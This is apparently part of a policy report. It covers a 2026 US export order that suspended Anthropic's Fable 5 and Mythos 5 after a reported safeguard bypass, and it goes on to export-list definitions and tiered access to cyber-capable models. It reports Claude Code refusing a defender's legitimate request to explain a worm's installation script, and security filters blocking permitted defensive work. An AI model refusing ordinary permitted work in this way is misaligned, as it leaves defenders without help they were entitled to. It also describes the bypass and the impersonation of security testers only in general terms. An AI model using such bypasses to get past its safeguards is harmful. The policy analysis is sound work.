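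The letter did not bar American citizens from using the models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Email addresses and payment cards are not enough to distinguish an American from a foreign national living in the United States. By about 10 pm Anthropic had suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

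Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Lutnick made the first concession in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the letter's main provision, which let organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Fable 5 remained under the order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time.

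Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, therefore came back first. This is understandable, because officials could vet a short list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but not the general public. The order of return suggests that Commerce cared at least as much about who was using the models as about the flaw in Fable's safeguards. The reported bypass cannot by itself explain why the first letter covered Mythos 5, which was never on public sale, and the quarrel over the partner list is a better explanation.

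Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, but customers using it through other cloud companies waited somewhat longer. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the wider group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June directly, though the law firm is not a neutral commentator because it represented a company suing over the order. In the letter, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.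 He set no criteria for this decision and offered no hearing or appeal.

Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It promised to give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the evaluators could test both before release. It also promised to share information about serious bypasses quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

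Anthropic also trained a new filter against the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases and that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at the security company Corridor, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. More than 80 security executives and researchers had signed it by 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos says the White House was alarmed by the model's ability to write proofs of concept, which are code that demonstrates a flaw. He said only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. The letter added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model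 Kimi 2.7, could do what Amazon had found Fable 5 doing.

Anthropic tested this claim and reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. It also reports that all eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model already on sale, could reproduce the one demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and reached a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that normal defenders ask.

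These witnesses are not entirely independent. Anthropic ran the tests on other models and showed Moussouris the report. Amazon says it does not discuss the details of its security advice to governments. Still, anyone with the report could repeat the tests on publicly available models, and the government has published nothing that contradicts the results.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This argument is about what the underlying model can do, and the demonstration matters only as a sign that the safeguards might fail. That worry is reasonable, since Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, for models in general. If that happened to Fable 5, the public would have something close to Mythos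 5.

But the worry depends on the small bypass leading to a large one, and no public evidence shows that it did. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5. It classed Amazon's technique as minor because the technique unlocked only tasks that the filters block as an extra margin of safety. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

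Stamos and his co-signatories argue convincingly that the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Their argument is less convincing as a complete answer to the government, because equal results on one small task do not show that Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5 would be equally dangerous if their safeguards failed. Officials, though, would have needed to show how likely such a failure was.

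The remedy would have been a poor fit even then, because a licence requirement for foreigners does not restrict American criminals. The order shut them out only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that evaluates advanced models, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own evaluators praised the safeguards of a model that the department had already banned.

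### Congress and the courts

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the finding about military intelligence and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, who in the administration could decide to restore access, and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement.

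Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Stopping the models worldwide therefore involved fewer departments than licensing a single foreign customer would have.

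Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI. His testimony does not establish what CAISI had concluded by 12 June, which is the most important missing fact in the case.

The only known lawsuit against the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's court complaint, which described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that the government had exceeded its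 powers under the export-control statutes and asked the court to set the order aside.

Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case once access returned. No court has ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export, so Commerce remains free to send another such letter. Another challenge could easily end without a ruling, because an order that lasts 18 days will usually be over before a judge can decide on it, and the developer, which has the most at stake, also has the best reason to negotiate. American courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always too brief to litigate, but someone has to keep the case going to argue that.

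### Lost access for defenders

The open letter claimed that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". This is true of Mythos 5. Organisations using it to find flaws in their own software lost access for two weeks, or longer if they were outside the annex. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access partway through an evaluation.

The claim is weaker for Fable 5, and it is hard to reconcile with the critics' other argument. If cheaper public models could do the security work that alarmed the White House, defenders could use those models too. Fable's filters were also so strict that security specialists were joking about them on launch day. People hunting for vulnerabilities therefore probably lost much less than programmers who used Fable 5 for ordinary work, for which it was a very good tool.

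Nobody has shown how many flaws stayed unfixed longer because of the shutdown. The letter's first signatories wrote two days after it began, too early to count delayed repairs. A useful measure would be the number of flaws the Glasswing partners fixed in the weeks before, during and after the shutdown.

The new filter's drawbacks will outlast the order. Anthropic concedes that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gives no figure. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Other developers may now become stricter about security work to avoid the same treatment. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is a prediction by security professionals.

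### Foreign staff

The effect on foreign staff is better documented, because the letter named them as a class. Legion's Canadian developers could not have used the models even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to work with the company's models. The exemption of 26 June lifted that requirement only for Mythos 5.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and argue that such a ban locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own laboratories' best models. They cite figures showing that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. But many of these engineers must be American citizens or lawful permanent residents, whom the export rules do not count as foreign. The share locked out is therefore lower than 70 percent, though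 it could still be large enough to disrupt a laboratory badly.

### Did customers move to Chinese models?

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the market's reply. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and they count that as a response too.

Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 in response to an order issued the previous evening, because training a large model takes weeks or months and testing adds more time. The company could have brought forward a planned release or rewritten its advertising overnight, and its promise of access without borders was well timed. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its own model as free from "the risk of export controls", which is good evidence that competitors saw a selling point, but not that it led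 customers to buy.

The usage figures are also weak evidence of the order's effect. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers choose among many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. The 18-day order may have added to this rise but cannot explain it, since most of it must have come before June. Price may also have contributed, because the Chinese models are much cheaper. Anthropic's share during the shutdown would be little better as evidence, since its two best models were off the market. The number of customers who came back in July and August would be more informative, but Graylin and Rosenwasser published their article before those figures existed, on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned.

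The evidence of a change in political opinion is firmer. Nolan quotes French and British politicians, including former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who took the shutdown as proof that their countries depend too heavily on American companies. Spencer Fane now advises businesses to cover sudden government shutdowns in their AI contracts and to require suppliers to have a substitute ready. Customers who follow this advice will find it easier to leave Claude, though they may keep buying it.

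### Export control as an emergency brake

The order stopped both hosted models quickly. A request early on Friday afternoon had failed, but the models were offline everywhere less than five hours after the letter arrived. Commerce needed no new regulation, court order or consent from another department. The threat of penalties also gave it bargaining power, and it obtained commitments covering Anthropic's future models as well. Kessler made the wider use of that power explicit when discussing developers that might not follow the formally voluntary pathway in the executive order of 2 June. He told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, notes that OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

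The order was much worse at blocking only the people it targeted. It was aimed at foreigners but also shut out Americans, and a list of exempt organisations took two weeks to produce. A host that already verified its customers' nationality could have complied by cutting off far fewer people, but it would have had to collect that information from hundreds of millions of people beforehand.

It is unknown whether the order prevented any attack. Anthropic later found no cyber misuse of either model, but this is weak evidence either way because Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the letter arrived. Attackers also still had their usual tools. In the same week, Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model, which the order did not cover, to take over a machine with ransomware in a demonstration.

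Anthropic was also unusually easy to stop. It is American, it ran the models on servers it controlled, and it was preparing to go public, which made a long fight with the government very expensive. Its compliance is weak evidence of how a developer that preferred to go to court would respond, and the order provides no evidence of whether similar orders would work against a foreign developer or on weights that people have already downloaded.

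Officials also have to learn that there is an emergency, and they learned of this one because Amazon's researchers tested a partner's product and Amazon passed on the result. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. A company that finds a flaw in its own model now has to consider that reporting it might take the product off the market. Companies also have a new reason to report flaws in their rivals' models to the government.

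## Export lists: defining the controlled model by compute, weights or cyber capability

The June order named two models from one company, so Commerce did not have to define the kind of model it was controlling. But an entry on an export list binds every exporter, so it must be clear enough for each one to work out whether its own model needs a licence. Governments have tried to define controlled models by the computing power used to train them, by their weights, and by what they can do in a cyberattack.

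### What an entry must define

A list entry has to define the controlled item, set how capable or large it must be, and specify which transfers and destinations need a licence. It also has to establish whether altered copies are covered. Suppose a developer in Texas trains its listed model further on legal documents, compresses it to half its size and sends it to a customer in Brazil. The numbers in the file are all different, but most of the model's ability remains, and the developer needs to know whether the altered model still counts as the listed item.

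A list entry usually stays in force for years, whereas Lutnick's letter was withdrawn after 18 days. The entry's wording therefore has to work for models that nobody has built yet. But a list entry gives exporters advance notice and applies the same rule to competitors with similar products.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, it is about six times the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13), or 10^26, operations.

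Compute is the easiest test to apply. A developer knows how much it will use before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips, and officials can roughly check the figure against chip records. The test covers large general models before anyone knows what they can do. But it misses smaller models trained specifically for hacking or on a stronger model's answers, and it also covers large models that are not very good at hacking.

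A compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so dangerous models fall below the threshold, while cheaper chips bring more ordinary models above it. Raising the threshold excludes the ordinary models but also lets more dangerous ones escape control.

### Possession of weights

An export-list entry for model weights controls the transfer of a file. This fits easily into export law but leaves out the use of hosted models, which is how the attackers in Anthropic's published cases operated.

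A control on exporting model weights requires little measurement, since a company knows whether it is sending them. But a spam filter has weights too, so the list entry needs a second test to identify which models to control. The entry must also specify how much retraining turns a controlled model into a new one. Weights remain a workable category as models improve, although distillation, which trains another model on the controlled model's outputs, can get around the control.

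### Measured cyber capability

Of the three criteria, tested cyber capability is the closest measure of the danger. Evaluators give a model programs with known flaws in an isolated environment and count how often it produces a working exploit. A control based on these tests can cover a small model specialized in hacking that a compute threshold would miss, and exclude a large model that is poor at hacking.

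It is hard to decide where to set a capability threshold. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026, completed 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) on the ExploitBench test, and Claude Mythos Preview completed 56 (13.7 percent), according to Anthropic's figures in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). If the attempts were independent, chance alone would often produce a gap that size between two equally good models. Yet an export list with a threshold of 13 percent would control Mythos Preview and not GLM-5.3. CAISI's combined tests, by contrast, placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier.

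Scores also depend on the tools the model gets, the number of attempts, and whether its safeguards are on. Fable 5, for example, would score much lower than Mythos 5 because of its filters. For a transfer of weights, it makes sense to test the model without safeguards, because whoever holds the weights can remove them. For hosted use, it makes more sense to test the service as customers receive it.

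A developer that wants to avoid a licence has a reason to test half-heartedly, so a government would need its own evaluators or auditors. It would also have to replace the tests regularly, because models eventually solve nearly all the tasks and developers may train on published ones.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments have already tried to control hacking tools by their function. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 in 2013, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and apply them through their own laws. The United States, Russia and most of Europe belong to it, but China does not. In December 2013, after activists had found Western surveillance software on dissidents' devices, the group added controls on "intrusion software".

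The definition required software to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path of execution so that it would run instructions from outside. Many ordinary exploits fit this description. The members controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

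The European Union adopted the controls at the end of 2014. In May 2015 BIS proposed an American version that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for products that had or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence).

Security researchers objected that the rule would cover their daily work. Someone in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product and explained to the company how to exploit it might be exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Discussing the finding with an Indian colleague at the next desk could be a deemed export. Commercial penetration-testing tools would need licences too. Google told BIS that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, and warned that waiting for them would leave its users exposed for longer.

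BIS received more than 250 comments and did not adopt the proposal. The United States then reopened negotiations with its Wassenaar partners. Its technical advisers included Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also replaced the broad word "operation" with "command and control", which fits an attacker directing software on a victim's machine much better than it fits routine testing.

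BIS issued its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. A new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets companies send the controlled tools to most destinations without applying for a licence. It excludes embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea and, with some carve-outs, government users in countries including China and Russia. It is also unavailable if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item against a computer system without the system owner's permission.

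The researchers were right about the 2015 text, and the final exception is much better because it depends on the recipient and the purpose as well as the code. But reaching it took more than eight years, and the tools it covers changed far more slowly than AI models do. The wording would also miss most of the models that worry governments now, because a general model that happens to be good at hacking is not "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, even if it generates a great deal of it.

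### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, combined weights and compute by creating entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The entry required a licence for exports to every country, though companies based in the United States and certain close allies could use an exception for many transfers. Applications for most other recipients faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with advanced American chips, so a developer could not avoid it just by training abroad.

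Published weights were exempt regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. This was consistent with the general exclusion for published material, but it meant that a closed model could be controlled while an open-weight model with identical abilities, which anybody could copy, was exempt. The exemption was easier to defend in early 2025, when officials regarded open-weight models as weaker than the best closed ones.

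The entry did not test for hacking ability. The developer of a highly capable attack model could avoid the control by training it with fewer than 10^26 operations, while a large closed model built for translation would need a licence. The entry used compute as a proxy for every danger, including weapons development, which was reasonable for a first rule but too crude for cyber misuse alone.

Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because BIS announced in May 2025, shortly before the main requirements were due to apply, that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that BIS formally removed most of the rule, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026. The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, but he relied on other powers. As a result, there is no evidence of how well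 a weights entry works in practice.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the catalogue has a prohibited part and a restricted part. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad and need permission for restricted ones.

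The additions were a draft, open for comment until 15 November, but the announcement also imposed a registration duty that applied at once. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology to a foreign party, licenses it for use abroad, or lets its owner or controller become a foreign entity. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The company must identify itself and the recipient, and give the destination, intended use and expected price. The duty also covers exports already under way.

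Registration is not a licence, and the announcement sets no test for transfers to pass. One company, MiniMax, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026).

The draft has three tests for large models, and meeting any one is enough:

- The developer trained the model with at least 10^26 operations.
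- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute figure matches the American one. A translation of the Diffusion Rule by the Chinese think tank CCID, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), had been circulating for government departments to use since May 2025, but this does not prove that the ministries copied the number. The parameter test is easy to check, but parameter count is a poor measure of compute or skill because many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

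The ranking test, the most original of the three, never needs updating because the top ten changes as the field advances. It can also cover an efficient model trained with little compute. But a company planning a sale two months ahead cannot know whether its model will still be in the top ten by then. If other countries released ten better models, the test would no longer cover the company's model, even though its capabilities had not changed. Unless officials choose the evaluations carefully, a high rank may also reflect skill at mathematics or writing that has little bearing on cyberattacks.

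The draft deals with hacking separately. It would prohibit the export of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, according to Xie and Huang's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The ministry's spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems.

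Ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds, but the ministry's public explanation gives none for these two. Almost any strong coding model can write malicious code, so a broad reading would ban the export of models that other parts of the draft only restrict. A more natural reading is that the prohibition covers dedicated tools and methods, while general models would fall under the three tests above.

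Putting vulnerability discovery on the restricted list revives the complaint researchers made in 2015. The ministry says that products made with listed technologies are not controlled, so a report describing one flaw would probably not need an export licence, though a method for finding flaws might. Xie and Huang describe easier procedures for activities such as joint research using foreign resources, but none specifically for vulnerability disclosure. A 2021 Chinese regulation already forbids giving information about undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

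The Chinese draft and the American order of June differ most on hosted use. Under the draft, installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though lower-risk cases, such as a company's own overseas cloud, could get automatic licences. Offering the same model to foreigners through an app, a website or an API would not count as an export, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. A foreign criminal could therefore use a restricted Chinese model without its host needing an export licence. The spokesperson gave this exemption for restricted large models and did not say whether it extends to a hosted service built on the prohibited malicious-code technology.

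The draft does not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, and new open-source releases would get automatic licences. The controls would therefore help Beijing monitor private transfers more than they would keep capable weights from spreading.

The final text could be narrower than the draft. The ministry published an earlier draft revision in late 2022 and took about a year to finish it. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *因时而变*, found that the ministry had cut or narrowed several entries in response to industry comments. That revision reduced the catalogue from 164 entries to 134. On 28 October, while comments were still open, Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the ministry's pages. A final list within weeks of the 15 November deadline would be quick compared with the earlier revision, and the registration duty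 continues until there is a final list.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The BIS rule that removed 4E091 did not replace it with another entry for models. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) instead controls the chips in foreign data centres that rent out computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

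The rule also applies when a data centre abroad starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Centres already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. BIS (2026) presented this as closing the rental gap that had also prompted the Remote Access Security Act. The licence covers the chips, which cross borders, so BIS did not have to treat every session on a rented computer as an export.

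According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, these would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is strict for a company that wants to train a leading model.

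The limit is very loose for a criminal who wants to use a model. A server with eight H100s can run many large open-weight models, and it accounts for about 1 percent of the limit. Attackers using a hosted model need no advanced chips of their own. BIS lists cyber-espionage among its reasons for the rule and says it wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training. Limiting the running of models could hamper a Chinese company operating thousands of agents on rented chips. Otherwise, the rule can affect cyber misuse only slowly, by weakening or delaying future Chinese models, and it does nothing about copies that already exist.

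### Three invented models

Suppose a capability entry covers any model that builds working exploits in at least 10 percent of test attempts with its safeguards off. A closed general model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations succeeds in 14 percent. A closed cyber specialist, trained with only 5 × 10^25, succeeds in 25 percent. An open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26, mostly on scientific and medical text, succeeds in 4 percent. None has two trillion parameters, and only the general model ranks in the world's top ten. The last column treats all three as Chinese models.

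| Model | Compute above 10^26 | Unpublished weights | Cyber score of 10% or more | Former US entry 4E091 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed general model | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Restricted |
| Closed cyber specialist | Free | Controlled | Controlled | Free | Possibly caught by the cyber entries |
| Open-weight model | Controlled | Free once published | Free | Free once published | Automatic licence for release; free once public |

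A compute threshold alone gets both difficult cases wrong, since it exempts the model that is best at hacking of the three and controls the one that is worst. 4E091 would also not have covered the specialist. Existing American controls on intrusion software might cover it, because its developer designed it to write exploits, but the 2022 exception would then allow most sales to private customers in friendly countries.

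The capability test gives the most sensible results in this example, partly because the example assumes scores that everyone accepts. Its result for the open-weight model is less reliable than it looks, because anyone could train the released model further on exploits, at a small fraction of the original cost, and raise its score well above 10 percent.

A better entry would combine the three definitions. Models trained with more than a set amount of compute would have to be tested, and exporting the weights of any that scored above a set level for cyber capability would require a licence. Smaller models trained for security work would still escape testing unless the entry also covered them. Covering them would bring in many defensive tools, so the entry would need exceptions like those that took Wassenaar's members and BIS eight years to write.

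## Tiered access: how users of cyber-capable models are verified and monitored

The American licence exception for intrusion software depends on who receives a tool and what they intend to do with it. An exporter usually judges this once, before shipping, while the host of an AI model can keep judging it for as long as the customer uses the service. Anthropic and OpenAI do this through tiered access, which gives verified users capabilities or lighter filtering that the public does not get. The companies run these programmes voluntarily, although the US government helps Anthropic vet users in the highest tier.

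### Why filters stop so many defenders

The safeguards on a public model mostly check the text of requests. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use a fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to scan every conversation for information related to cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Two of the three models add a second classifier that can pause an answer partway through and pass it to a separate model, which allows or withholds it. Suspicious behaviour can also trigger a review of the user's other conversations and eventually lead to a ban.

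An honest request can look exactly like a criminal one. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a case from spring 2026 in which its writer was studying a worm hidden in a software package and asked Claude Code to explain the package's installation script. The worm searched for Claude Code's files, so Claude Code's users had good reason to want the answer. Claude Code refused and linked to Anthropic's usage policy and its form for verified access. This is one person's account, partly from memory, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

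Even an accurate filter produces many such refusals, because attackers are rare. Suppose a host has one million users, of whom 0.1 percent, or 1,000, are malicious. Its filter flags 95 percent of the malicious users and 1 percent of the legitimate ones. That gives 950 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, so the share of flags that are right is

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7 percent.

The filter also misses 50 malicious users. If only 0.01 percent of users were malicious, fewer than 1 percent of the users it flags would be malicious.

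A reviewer spending ten minutes on each of the 10,940 flags would need about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year, which a large host can staff. The filter is a greater burden on defenders, because it blocks them before anyone has reviewed the flag, and a worm can keep spreading while they wait.

### How vetting changes the base rate

Vetting creates a group with a lower base rate, meaning a lower proportion of malicious users. Suppose 20,000 of the million users apply for verified access, and 100 of them are malicious. The checks admit 90 percent of honest applicants and 5 percent of malicious ones. The programme then has 17,910 honest members and five malicious ones, so about one member in 3,600 is malicious, compared with one in 1,000 among all users.

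Vetting also makes the public filter more accurate. Security professionals ask many of the questions that look like attacks, so suppose the admitted members had caused 8,000 of the 9,990 false alarms. Without them, the filter flags about 945 malicious users and 1,990 legitimate ones, so nearly a third of its flags are correct. The host could also make the public filter stricter, since most honest specialists now have another way to get access.

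Among the members, fewer than one in a thousand of the old filter's flags would be correct, so it would be almost useless for deciding whom to block. The host therefore loosens the filter and relies more on logs and verified identities. But the five malicious members now have better tools, and each can do more damage. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends heavily on how many malicious applicants get in, which a host cannot measure well because it learns about them only when it catches them.

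### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a hospital hires a twelve-person penetration-testing firm in Leeds to test its network. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* explains what the firm would have to do to use Claude for this.

An administrator submits one application for the whole company through an online portal. The application includes the firm's legal name, address and registration number and a description of its security work. The person applying also goes through an identity check. For individual applicants, this check requires a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie.

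The firm must then show that it does offensive testing. A recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw is enough, as is a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm with neither can show that it registered at least a year ago, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers, and has a redacted report or client reference from the past twelve months. It must also attest that it carries out background checks, controls the devices its staff use, and uses phishing-resistant logins.

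Anthropic aims to answer such applications within two weeks but currently takes longer because of high demand. While the firm waits, Anthropic gives it a lower tier if the firm qualifies for one. After approval, the administrator turns on access for a separate workspace and adds only the named testing team. The cyber filters loosen in that workspace, while the firm's other workspaces keep the public settings. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, do not change.

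The firm is still not allowed to test the hospital's systems, because membership covers only a member's own systems. Client work, which is a testing firm's ordinary job, needs a second approval that takes about a week. Under the "managed service" option, the firm's staff operate the model and the hospital receives only a finished report that the staff have reviewed.

Anthropic normally keeps members' data so that it can monitor for misuse, and people can review the flags its automated systems raise. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without having their data retained. The exemption protects confidential client material but removes much of the evidence Anthropic would need to catch a malicious member.

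Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A firm it turns down can reapply after seven days and can keep using the public models in the meantime.

### The person, the request and the target

In these steps, the host checks who the user is, whether the tier allows that kind of request, and whether the owner of the target system has agreed. The result of one check does little to predict the others, because a certified tester can attack a company without permission and an unknown student can legitimately test a server at home.

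Verifying the user would have made it harder to pose as a security tester, as spies did in 2025, because a registration number and a client reference are much harder to invent than a claim in a prompt.

The weakest check is the one on whether the user is allowed to test the target. OpenAI requires that a request concern systems or data that the user owns, operates or has explicit authority to test. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Both companies largely rely on the user's word.

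A host could check that a website's owner has consented to testing by asking the tester to place a code on the site, much as companies that issue web certificates do. This would work for a hospital's public site but not for a router on a researcher's desk or a downloaded copy of someone else's program, both of which researchers often have the right to study.

### Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

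Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself when it began the programme in April 2026. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). It added about 150 organisations in June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. A separate programme let vetted security teams use the weaker Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards.

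Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, merged the two programmes into three tiers. All of them include Mythos 5.1, which even an independent researcher can now apply to use:

- *Defense Access* covers incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Organisations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
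- *Red Team Access* adds authorised penetration tests and the development of exploits and other attack tools. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
- *Specialized Access* has the fewest restrictions and is for teams authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and existing Glasswing members move into it.

A company does not qualify for the top tier just by operating a power grid, because most of its defensive work fits the lowest tier. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still meet some refusals for permitted work.

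Everyone else can use the public models to review code, patch known issues and look for flaws in their own source code. The filters are more likely to interrupt malware analysis or requests to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they were defenders. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers.

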